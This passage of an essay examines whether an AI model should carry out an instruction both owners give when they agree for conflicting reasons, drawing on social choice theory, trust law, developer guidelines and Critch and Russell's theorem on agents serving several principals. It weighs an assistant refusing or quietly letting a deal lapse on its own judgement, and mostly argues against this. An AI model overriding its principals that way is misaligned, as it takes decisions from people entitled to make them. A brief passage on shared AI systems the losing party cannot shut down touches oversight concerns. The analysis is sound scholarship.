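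The observer's neutrality also looks artificial for an AI system, which could easily form its own view of the regulator. But an assistant that relied on its own view would no longer be relying on the agreement. Mongin makes this point about the version of his story in which everybody knows what the bridge will do. An observer who supports the bridge in that version must have accepted either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists', and the groups' agreement plays no part. Similarly, an assistant that shared Ana's forecast and put her goals first could recommend signing, but only for Ana's reasons. Ben's support would add nothing, because the assistant would think he had misjudged the regulator.

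An evaluator may have to reject a unanimous judgement even when everyone reached it for the same reason. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say "odd", because there is a 90 per cent chance that the other person drew a black one. Someone who has drawn a black ball will say "even" for the same reason. If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is even, and both are wrong. Each of them would also realise this on hearing the other's answer.

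### Why an instruction is different

Deriving a right of refusal from Mongin's conclusion requires a large assumption, that the assistant should sign only if it has reason to think signing is better for the pair. If Ana owned the firm alone and told the assistant to sign, it wouldn't need to be convinced that the contract was good for her before signing. Its reason to sign would be that the firm is hers and she has decided.

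Mongin separates these two sorts of reason. Under what he calls democratic sovereignty, a political decision is legitimate because it originates with the people. He thinks the Pareto principle owes much of its appeal to this idea, although the two are distinct. In his example, sovereignty makes a unanimously elected president legitimate even if some of the voters wanted someone else. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call it into question. Democracies have long accepted majorities whose members voted the same way for conflicting reasons.

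An assistant that takes instructions is closer to an official carrying out a vote than to an economist assessing a policy. The official may believe that half the voters misunderstood the measure and still have a duty to implement it. On this view, the assistant can accept Mongin's entire argument about the bridge and still sign the contract.

Unlike an observer, who can decline to rank the options, an assistant can't avoid both of them. If it does nothing until the offer expires, the firm carries on as before and each owner gets 6, the option both rejected. Mongin's argument supports that result no more than it supports signing. The assistant needs another reason to choose between them, and the obvious one is that the people entitled to decide have done so.

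The same assistant can be an evaluator a minute later. If Ana and Ben ask "Should we sign?", they want to know which option is better, so the assistant should base its advice on the likely ruling and on what each of them stands to gain or lose, not on the fact that they both want to sign. The same applies if they write "Do whatever is best for both of us", because they have then handed over the decision along with the task. If a bank asks whether the contract is good for the owners, the assistant should not cite their unanimity as proof. Mongin's argument applies in full to all these cases, because the assistant has to judge what is good for the pair and their agreement is no evidence of it.

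The comparison with democracy is limited because an election usually follows a public debate, in which each side hears what the other expects, while Ana and Ben may have sent only one message each. Mongin also notes that citizens, strictly speaking, propose that something should be decided rather than decide for themselves. If neither owner can commit the firm alone, Ben's message is a proposal of this kind, and it takes effect only because Ana has sent one too. He has authority over his half of the decision, but he may be wrong about Ana's reasons for agreeing.

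### Whose money is at risk

Authority is easiest to defend when the people who decide also bear the result. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that the case for the Pareto principle is strong for decisions of "shared self-interest" and weak for decisions of "shared responsibility".

In his example, two investors would split the profits of a project that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and otherwise pays nothing. One investor gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and expects to get back 90 cents for every dollar, so both want to stay out. But if they averaged their forecasts for each event, both probabilities would be 0.5, the chance of success would be 0.25, and the expected return would be $2.50 on the dollar.

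Nehring thinks they should stay out. He assumes that each investor has heard everything the other has to say and still disagrees. Neither believes the average of their forecasts, and he regards telling them to act on it anyway as a classic case of paternalism. He offers two defences of their choice. The "pluralist" defence is that people can reasonably start from different assumptions, so a lasting disagreement doesn't show that anybody has reasoned badly. The "liberal" defence is that even if somebody has reasoned badly, people have a right to make mistakes in matters of their own interest.

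Nehring then changes one detail, making the same two people trustees of a fund for an under-age heir. Their preferences no longer count in themselves, and their forecasts matter only as information about what will benefit the heir. The liberal defence fails because trustees are not simply free to make mistakes with someone else's money. The pluralist defence also weakens, because the average forecast can serve as the group's own belief without implying that either trustee ought to share it. Because the events are independent, the trustees' forecasts for each event contain all the relevant information, and their shared conclusion adds nothing. Nehring concludes that the pair could properly invest although both oppose it. He admits that this is odd, since either trustee acting alone would be right to rely on his own forecast and not invest.

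The investors want the same thing and disagree only about how likely it is. By either investor's forecast, both do better by staying out, so their agreement would pass the common-forecast test. Ana and Ben want opposite things, and their agreement fails the test. Nehring describes the self-interest as only "possibly" shared, so his conclusion does extend to Ana and Ben. His investor example makes that conclusion easier to accept, because both investors miss a profit if they are wrong, whereas if Ana and Ben sign, one of them will lose something the other gains. The liberal defence still seems to hold, because each owner is gambling with his or her own result.

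It would not hold if Ana and Ben were running the firm for a niece who will inherit it at eighteen. Ana might think that the mass market would be good for the niece, and Ben that it would ruin her inheritance. The niece would bear the loss without having agreed to anything. The assistant would have much better grounds for treating the two messages as conflicting evidence about her interests. Many real firms fall between these cases, because employees and lenders also have something at stake. Nehring leaves such mixtures of self-interest and responsibility as an open problem.

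Trust law deals with a similar problem. A trustee holds property for other people, called beneficiaries, and normally has to follow the terms set by the person who provided it. In the English case of Saunders v Vautier (1841), a man had left stock in trust for his great-nephew, who was to receive it at 25, but the court let him have it when he came of age at 21. English courts apply the same rule to groups. If all the beneficiaries are adults of sound mind and are together entitled to the whole of the property, they can end the trust and tell the trustee where to transfer it, without giving reasons. If they keep the trust going, however, they cannot dictate how the trustee uses a discretion, as an English court held in Re Brockbank (1948). Some American courts give beneficiaries less power. In Claflin v Claflin (1889), a father had left his son money in instalments, the last of them due at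 30, and the Massachusetts court refused to let the son have it all early because this would defeat the father's purpose. Neither rule depends on whether the beneficiaries agree for compatible reasons. If Ana and Ben own their firm outright, they resemble beneficiaries under the Saunders rule. If a founder or investor has attached conditions to the firm, those conditions might give the assistant grounds to refuse, but the grounds would apply equally if Ana and Ben had identical forecasts.

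The power to end a trust suggests that if an assistant refuses to sign, it should say so openly, so that Ana and Ben can take the task back and sign for themselves. The refusal then delays them only a little. If the assistant quietly lets the offer expire, or if it alone holds the credentials needed to sign, it has made the decision for them.

### The case for signing

Nobody involved objects to the contract, so it is hard to say on whose behalf the assistant would be refusing. Nehring observes that requiring a group to base its decision on reasons can protect a minority, because the outcome the minority favors may have better support. When everyone wants the same outcome, there is no minority to protect and, as he puts it, "no need for legitimation without contestation".

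Ana and Ben also know they are taking a risk, since each sees a one-in-five chance of losing. If the assistant would let Ana take this gamble with a firm of her own, Ben's wish to take it too seems a poor reason to stop her. People with conflicting forecasts trade with each other constantly. Someone who sells a share often expects the price to fall, while the buyer expects it to rise, and a stockbroker who refused such orders would have to refuse most of them.

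The main reply is that people can exercise authority properly only if they know what they are deciding. Someone who buys a share knows that the seller was willing to part with it, but Ben has no equivalent knowledge about Ana. When he learns that she also wants to sign, he may well infer that she expects a rejection too, and become more confident. Ana may draw the opposite conclusion from his message. Their agreement could therefore make them both more confident in incompatible forecasts, and the assistant may be the only one able to see this.

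This is a serious reply, but it no longer applies once the owners learn what the assistant knows. Like Nehring's investors, they would then have heard each other out and still disagree. If they repeat the instruction, neither is relying on a mistaken idea of why the other agrees. The reply therefore gives the assistant a reason to tell the owners what it knows before signing, but no reason to refuse once it has told them.

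### The case against signing

Someone who opposes signing can accept that both owners consented but argue that they consented to different things. Ana agreed to the contract thinking it will probably take the firm into the mass market, while Ben agreed thinking it will probably keep the firm out. Each would reject the contract if the assistant described it as the other understands it.

The contract is also certain to make one owner lose, because either ruling will leave one of them with 0 when they could have had 6. An ordinary risk taken for two clients might still turn out well for both. An assistant that ought to avoid harming its principals would therefore know that signing would harm one of them, though not which one. Some economists build a similar idea into the Pareto principle. Mongin calls them the ex post school, after the Latin for "afterwards", because they count unanimity only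 about outcomes, not about choices made while the outcome is still uncertain. Neither of the contract's outcomes is better than the status quo for both owners, so by this standard their agreement doesn't support signing.

A defender of signing can answer that Ana and Ben agreed to the same document, with the same two possible results. They expect different results, but so do the parties to most deals, and consent to a risk includes consent to the chance that it goes badly. The ex post standard doesn't favor the status quo either, since whichever way the regulator rules, one owner will get 10 instead of 6 and be glad they signed. Nehring's charge of paternalism also applies here, because an assistant that refused would be overruling two adults about a firm they own.

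By the values that the owners now report, one of them must lose, but those values contain forecasts, so the loss is also less certain than it looks. Mongin reports a criticism of the ex post school, made by the philosopher John Broome among others, and finds it powerful. The criticism is that an outcome a decision theorist treats as final is never really final, because its value depends on further things that nobody yet knows. Ana rates life in a specialist workshop at 0, but this figure sums up her expectations about years of work she hasn't done, and she may find that she enjoys the work.

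These answers don't remove the whole case against signing. If Ben would lose his home after a bad ruling, the assistant would have good reason to hesitate, and his agreement might not be enough to remove it. But that reason comes from the size of the loss, and it would apply equally if Ben owned the firm alone and wanted to take the same gamble, or if he and Ana had identical forecasts. Their conflicting forecasts add the certainty that one of them will be disappointed. That seems too little to justify a refusal when the disappointment is of a kind that adults may normally risk.

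### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including how far they should defer to the people they work for. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user wants.

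Claude should also follow many instructions without being given a reason. Askell and colleagues compare operators, the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, to an employer who gives a new employee an odd-sounding order. An airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather. A sensible employee would guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be giving advice about delays, and would comply even if they couldn't think of the reason. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm from an instruction grows. By this standard, an assistant that knew nothing about Ana's and Ben's forecasts could sign, so the difficulty arises only because this one knows them.

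Askell and colleagues tell Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. "Sign the contract" is not ambiguous, so the assistant needn't ask what it means. They also want Claude to be forthright, which means volunteering information that a user would want even if the user hasn't asked for it. Ben would presumably want to know that his partner expects the ruling he dreads, which gives the assistant a reason to speak up even though the request is clear.

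The constitution allows Claude to refuse, but the bar is higher. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks it to. A contract that leaves one owner with a business they dislike would not normally count as severe harm. If Claude does decline a task, it should say that it isn't helping, but it need not explain why. The rules for conflicts between principals don't help much either. They tell Claude to side with the operator when an operator and a user want different things, unless this would mean, for example, deceiving users in ways that damage their interests. Ana and Ben have the same role and want the same thing, so there is no conflict for these rules to resolve.

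OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases the human agency value as meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

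Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to the contract example. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally, because people don't foresee everything. It also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants, because that would replace the person's judgement with the model's own. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can bring these up where appropriate. But even a confident guess about what the user would decide after reflection does not count as the user's decision. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

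The assistant should give Ana and Ben a chance to reconsider the contract and then act on what they say. It may predict, perhaps correctly, that if they talked, both would move towards a forecast of 0.5 and then withdraw the request. But they haven't talked or withdrawn it, so refusing because of that prediction would go against OpenAI's instructions to its models.

In an earlier revision, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Conflicting forecasts don't fit this category well. Ben's probability of 0.2 isn't false in the way that a wrong date is, and it won't become false if the regulator approves the product. Ben and Ana may also each have decent evidence for their forecasts. An assistant that checked each message separately could find both premises reasonable and miss the conflict between them.

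The advice to help people reflect is harder to apply when they share an assistant, because helping one person reconsider can leave another worse off by that other person's own forecast. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. If the model suggests waiting and the user thinks better of it, the person who changes course is also the person the model was meant to help. Suppose instead that the assistant tells Ben about Ana's forecast, and he adopts it and withdraws. Ana then loses a contract that she still expects to be better than the status quo. If Ana adopted Ben's forecast and withdrew, Ben would lose in the same way.

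## Agents designed to satisfy each principal by that principal's own forecast

Suppose Ana and Ben must buy one of two assistants before they ask for anything. One signs any contract from which both owners expect to gain, and the other refuses when their forecasts conflict. Ana and Ben each expect 8 if the assistant signs the contract and 6 if it refuses, so both would buy the one that signs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develop this idea into a theorem about how an agent must behave to give its principals as much as possible by their own forecasts. The theorem is the most developed formal case for honouring spurious unanimity, although Critch does not recommend building agents this way.

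### What the principals choose

In the setup, one agent acts for two principals over a fixed number of steps, and the results extend to larger groups. At each step the agent observes something and then acts. Its policy specifies an action, or a probability for each possible action, after every history of observations and actions. Each principal has a utility function and a model of the world, which gives probabilities for how the world will respond to the agent's actions and for what the agent will observe. The two models must have the same possible actions and observations but can otherwise differ completely.

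The principals choose the policy together before the agent starts. Critch and Russell assume that both know the policy and each other's forecasts, that both know that they know, and so on. Each principal has therefore had a chance to learn from the other's forecast and still disagrees. In a footnote they relax this slightly, requiring only that the principals have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the agent cannot mediate. The theorem could apply to Ana and Ben once they have discussed the regulator, but not while each is unaware of what the other expects.

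A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. Because each principal's expected utility comes from that principal's own model, the agent ends up settling bets.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell's main example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it divides the cake.

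| Policy | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 20, Bob 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Winner takes all | Alice 30, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 30 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both principals prefer the policy under which whoever guessed the colour correctly gets the whole cake. The colour was irrelevant to each of them separately, but their disagreement makes it relevant to the robot's decision. Critch and Russell compare this with two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year affects nothing else they plan to do, but whoever holds the stakes now needs to know it.

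A robot that maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not follow this policy, and no choice of weights would let both Alice and Bob expect 27. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, an even split always scores 20, while giving Alice everything scores 30r. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if r is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if r is below one third, and splits it if r is between those values. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but one person would still never get more than half.

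### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to change the weights as it learns. At every step, it chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(action) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(action)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first principal's model gave to everything the agent has observed, given what the agent did. E₁ is the first principal's expected utility from the action, according to that principal's model after updating on the same observations. P₂ and E₂ are the equivalents for the second principal. The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own model, and it gives more weight to the principal whose model better predicted its observations.

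If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the agent multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it all. The agent follows the winner-takes-all policy whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, or roughly 18% and 82%. Outside that range, the principal with the lower starting weight gets only part of the cake, or none, even after guessing correctly. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and Critch points out that serving one principal and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal.

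Suppose Ana and Ben's contract lets the agent cancel it after the ruling and return both owners to 6. If the regulator approves the product, an agent with fixed, equal weights will cancel, because 6 is better than the average of 5 from keeping the contract. It will also cancel after a rejection, so signing will have achieved nothing. Critch and Russell's agent would multiply Ana's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.2 after an approval. Keeping the contract would then score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 6 for cancelling, so the agent would keep it and Ana would get the result she had bet on.

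### Why the weights must change

The proof treats each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The agent can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between two policies and then stick with the result, so it can also reach any point on the line between them. The reachable points therefore form a shape without dents. At any Pareto-optimal point on its edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point maximizes the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities.

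Critch and Russell then treat the weights as probabilities. They imagine a single world in which one hidden coin toss decides both how the world works and whose utility counts. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability w₂, the same is true of Bob. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum from the graph, so finding a Pareto-optimal policy for two people becomes an ordinary problem for one decision-maker.

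A single decision-maker who cannot see the coin would use observations as evidence about how it landed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the chance that the coin favoured Alice becomes proportional to w₁ times the probability of the observations under her model. These updated probabilities are the changing weights in the theorem.

If Alice and Bob have the same forecasts, their models always give the observations the same probability. The agent multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. The agent therefore maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi assumed that the group, like each of its members, maximizes expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Critch and Russell derive the fixed weights from Pareto optimality alone. *Complete Class*,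 an essay on the foundations of decision theory, uses the same geometric argument to explain both results.

The hidden coin is also the least natural part of the construction. Critch calls it a fiction because it links how the world works to whose utility should count. A red cake is evidence that Alice is better at predicting cakes, but not an independent reason to feed her instead of Bob. The agent treats it as a reason because Alice and Bob both wanted that arrangement before they knew the colour.

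### What Alice and Bob lose

Alice and Bob get 40 units in total if they split the cake and 30 if they bet on it, whatever its colour. The bet yields less because the second half of the cake is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first half, but 20 to someone who has none. Yet the amounts Alice and Bob expect from the bet add up to 54.

If they shared a forecast that gave red a probability of q, Alice would expect 30q from the bet and Bob would expect 30(1 − q). Alice would expect more than the 20 she gets from an even split only if q were above two thirds, and Bob only if q were below one third. Their agreement therefore fails the common-forecast test, which requires a single forecast under which both would gain.

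The agent honours agreements like this one and also looks for more of them. Alice and Bob asked for a policy that neither could improve without hurting the other. A policy has that property only when no further bets would appeal to both, so their request led to a bet on the colour of a cake, which neither had asked for. An assistant that only carried out requests would sign Ana and Ben's contract when they brought it, while an agent that followed the theorem would go through everything on which they disagreed and offer them a bet on it.

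Signing the contract is consistent with the theorem, since under any starting weights signing scores 8 and not signing scores 6. But the theorem describes what the principals would choose by their own forecasts, which the critics of spurious unanimity never disputed. It doesn't show that the choice is good for them. Critch said in an interview with Filan (2020) that he did not intend the result as a recommendation, and that he saw it partly as a negative result because such policies can turn out badly.

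### Getting rivals to share one agent

Critch and Russell defend the approach by considering what happens if the principals don't share an agent. An even division of the cake is irrelevant if Alice or Bob would rather buy a separate robot. Critch and Russell hope that making agents closer to Pareto-optimal would lead a team to share office software, a family to share its domestic robots, or several companies or countries to share a security system. They are most concerned about two countries deciding whether to cooperate on a powerful AI system. If the countries can't agree on its policy, each may rush to build its own and have less time to make it safe.

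Critch gave Filan a more precise version of this argument. Each side has some alternative to the agreement, and nobody knows exactly how attractive it is. If a plan could be made better for one side without making it worse for the other, leaving it unchanged creates a needless risk that the first side will choose its alternative. Critch sees Pareto optimality as a way to make cooperation as likely as possible.

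A numerical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose two countries are each 90% sure that their own approach to building a system is the better one. If they race, the country with the better approach gets 25 and the other gets nothing. Sharing a system equally would give each of them 20. Each expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 from the race, so both refuse equal terms. They might still agree to build a shared system that will serve whichever country's approach proves better. Suppose this system is worth 30 to that country, because nobody has had to hurry. Each country then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The winner gets more than it would from a race, and the loser gets nothing in either case. Compared with the race, the agreement passes the common-forecast test, because any forecast that gives both countries a chance of winning would make both expect to gain.

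In this example the countries' overconfidence would have led them to race, and the bet uses the same overconfidence to stop them. An agent that refused to settle bets would have left them worse off. But the example depends on both countries rejecting equal terms. If they expected only 15 from racing, they would accept 20 each without the bet. The bet's value therefore depends on what the countries would otherwise do. Ana and Ben's alternative to the contract is a safe 6 each, and nothing suggests that the agent's refusal to sign would lead them into anything like a race. They might simply sign the contract themselves.

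*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, gives the theorem a more limited role, reserving Critch and Russell's kind of policy for disagreements that discussion cannot resolve. It proposes that an AI service should first help people settle their factual disagreements. In its example, two rival teams agree in advance on who would probably win a race, then combine their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence. The survey also warns that if AI systems become good at finding plans that suit people with incompatible beliefs, people may have less reason to find out who is right, and their beliefs may become less accurate.

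### When the losing side wants to leave

Everyone agrees to the policy before the agent starts, but someone will regret it afterwards. Critch and Russell say their approach could help negotiations succeed, provided the principals still uphold the agreement once the agent has settled their bets. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose either person can stop the robot once it has seen the cake and insist on an even split. Bob will do so if the cake is red and Alice will if it is green, so each will end up with 20 either way. The bet works only if the loser cannot back out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* considers shared systems that any one overseer can shut down and others that can be shut down only with everyone's consent. The loser could escape the bet under the first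 arrangement, but under the second would be stuck with a system that now works mainly for someone else. That is worrying in a powerful AI system that people may need to correct.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) used FrozenLake, a simple simulated grid on which an agent walks towards a goal, to test how a losing principal's expectations would change. One principal wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach the second and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong square.

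In one run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards the second goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to the first. Those eight successes had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the slippery model, so they increased the first principal's relative weight about sixfold. In the other run, the ice was slippery and the agent's first move went wrong. This was impossible under the first principal's model, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to the second goal.

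Desai and colleagues then simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each point on the agent's path, using the losing principal's model. When the ice was not slippery, the second principal's estimated chance of success stayed good until the agent turned, then fell sharply. When the ice was slippery, the first principal's model showed after a single move that the agent would never reach the first goal. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals were simulated and could not leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not what people would do about it.

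### How one principal can come to dominate

The cake example involves a single bet, but an agent that runs for years will settle a new one with every observation. Critch told Filan that a principal with inaccurate beliefs would continually lose influence, because the agent would keep settling small bets against that person.

Even a modest disagreement can have this effect. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent runs the firm and starts by giving them equal weight. Ana thinks each customer enquiry has a 60% chance of leading to a sale, and Ben thinks it has a 50% chance. If Ana is right and 30 of the first 50 enquiries lead to sales, her weight will be about 2.7 times Ben's. After 500 enquiries at the same rate, it will be more than 23,000 times his. When they want different things, the agent will then almost always do what Ana wants, even in matters unrelated to sales.

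*Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) describes a similar pattern in a model of a financial market. When traders differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast comes to dominate the market. Traders who lose money in such a market may still have a vote and legal rights. *Complete Class* makes this contrast using futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on a society's goals and bet money on how to achieve them. Someone who bets badly in futarchy loses money but keeps an equal say over the goals. Critch's principals bet their say itself, which the essay describes as rather harsh.

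Principals who admit that they may be wrong can lose only a limited amount of influence. Suppose Ben had given a 10% chance to Ana's figure being correct. His model would then always assign the results at least a tenth of the probability that Ana's does, so her weight could never exceed ten times his, however many enquiries arrived. A principal who was certain suffers most, like the one in the FrozenLake experiment who lost all influence after one slip. But a limited loss can still be decisive, as it was when Alice's 9-to-1 advantage left Bob without any cake.

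*Complete Class* suggests that people would not bet everything away, and would want to look after anyone who did. If Alice disliked seeing Bob go hungry, her utility for taking the whole cake would be lower, and the agent might split it. That protects Bob only if Alice cares about him. Critch told Filan that he would like fairness to be a further constraint on such agents, but did not know how to balance it against cooperation.

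### Forecasts that the agent cannot see

To apply the formula, the agent needs each principal's real forecast. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Desai and colleagues' paper in 2018 and published the reviews. One reviewer doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. This reviewer admired the idea but thought that people often prefer a fair result to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Another reviewer was more hopeful, arguing that principals would have a reason to give the agent an accurate model because the agent rewards whoever predicts well.

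The cake example shows this hope is mistaken. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, tells the agent she is only 50% sure. If the cake is red, the weights will be 5 to 1 and she will get all of it. If it is green, the weights will be 5 to 9, so she will have about 36% of the total. The agent gives Bob everything only when her share is below one third, so it will split the cake. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real forecast, compared with 27 if she is honest. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 20 he would get from an even split.

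Bob can do the same. If both claim to be 50% sure, the weights never change and the agent splits the cake, so each gets 20. Each gains by understating their confidence, whatever the other does, but both would expect more if both were honest. Critch lists this incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems his approach has not yet solved.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a later essay on the theorem, helps explain why honesty fails. The weights move as they would if each principal bet influence by the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. But a selfish principal has no general reason to bet this way, because small changes in weight usually make no difference to what the agent does, while a change that crosses a threshold may alter it completely. Alice gains nothing from having 90% of the weight instead of 83%, but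 she loses a great deal if she falls below a third. The essay concludes that the bets make sense for the group even where they don't for its members.

The theorem's main condition is that the principals know each other's forecasts, and Critch told Filan that this almost never holds between people. When two people seem to disagree persistently, he said, further conversation always turns up a misunderstanding or some information that only one of them had. If he is right, an agent that starts settling bets early will often exploit a confusion that its principals could have cleared up.

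Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose Filan knew that the recording software protected privacy poorly and Critch wrongly assumed that it was fine. Both would agree to use it, and Critch would later suffer for his mistake. He called this a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, because the false belief that made him willing to cooperate also made the result bad for him. He thought his theorem was most likely to do harm if somebody put the formula into use and people signed up without realising what they were betting. An agent serving Ana and Ben would put them in that position if it used their forecasts to design a policy and showed each of them only the benefit they could expect.

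### Whether people need to share an agent

Critch and Russell's defence assumes that sharing an agent is worth a good deal. Experiments by Paliskara and Namchittai give some idea of how much. In them, a single agent produced better results for a group than one agent per user. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, measured by the value of the jobs completed. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

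Much of the gap came from poor coordination. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In another environment, groups of users placed shared orders and bookings, and one user in each group made a special request. The other agents nearly always sent this request to the agent that completed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

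Paliskara and Namchittai could often fix these failures without merging the agents. In the computing environment, they added a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, and teams serving four or eight users then did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, they told separate agents not to brush off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book the appointment before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without the extra instructions.

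These results weaken the case for bet-settling as a way to persuade people to share an agent. If separate agents with sensible procedures do about as well as a shared one, Ana and Ben lose little by keeping their own. If a shared agent does much better, an even division of the gains may be enough to attract them both. They don't need a policy that leaves one of them with nothing in either case. However, the experiments measured results for the group as a whole, and a shared agent may double the total while neglecting Ben's jobs. Critch and Russell's argument requires each principal to expect a gain.

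Separate agents would not remove the conflict between forecasts either. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that we cannot expect AI agents working for different principals to start with the same beliefs about one another's private information, and that these differences can make everyone worse off. If Ana's agent and Ben's agent negotiated the contract, one using a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, both would recommend signing, and each might never learn why the other had agreed.

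## Finding out why the group agrees and asking before acting

A shared assistant can learn why Ana and Ben agree more easily than two separate agents could, but it can infer almost nothing about their reasons from the request alone. Two owners who both expected approval and both wanted to enter the mass market would also write "sign". The assistant has to look beyond the request to find the conflict, and then decide whether to mention it.

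### What a choice reveals

When Ana asks for the contract, the assistant learns only that she expects signing to be better for her than not signing. That comparison depends on her forecast and on how much she values approval, rejection and the status quo, none of which the assistant knows. She might put the chance of approval at 0.8 and assign a utility of 10 to approval and 0 to rejection. Her request would also make sense if she held Ben's position, with a forecast of 0.2 and utilities of 0 and 10. If she preferred both rulings to the status quo, any forecast would explain it. An assistant that assumed both owners thought like Ana could therefore explain both requests and still be wrong about Ben's forecast and which ruling he prefers.

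*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that try to infer what people want from what they do. Both fields assume that people pursue some reward based on their beliefs about what their actions will lead to, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually need a great deal of data to narrow the possibilities, and Ana and Ben have made only one choice each. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to estimate the route preferences of Google Maps users.

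The problem is worse when people may be mistaken. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their moves around a simple grid. A few moves often fit several sets of preferences, so the model keeps the whole range of explanations. The assistant should likewise keep the whole range of explanations for a one-word request.

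*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies the reverse of the contract example. Two simulated people share a goal but disagree about how a robot can best achieve it, so they choose differently between short stretches of the robot's behaviour. The method assumes that each person judges a stretch by what happens in it and what they expect to happen afterwards. It recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, although it needed many comparisons and a correct model of how the people chose. Ana and Ben's assistant can apply this by asking about parts of a decision, which can separate their goals from their beliefs when a verdict on the whole decision does not.

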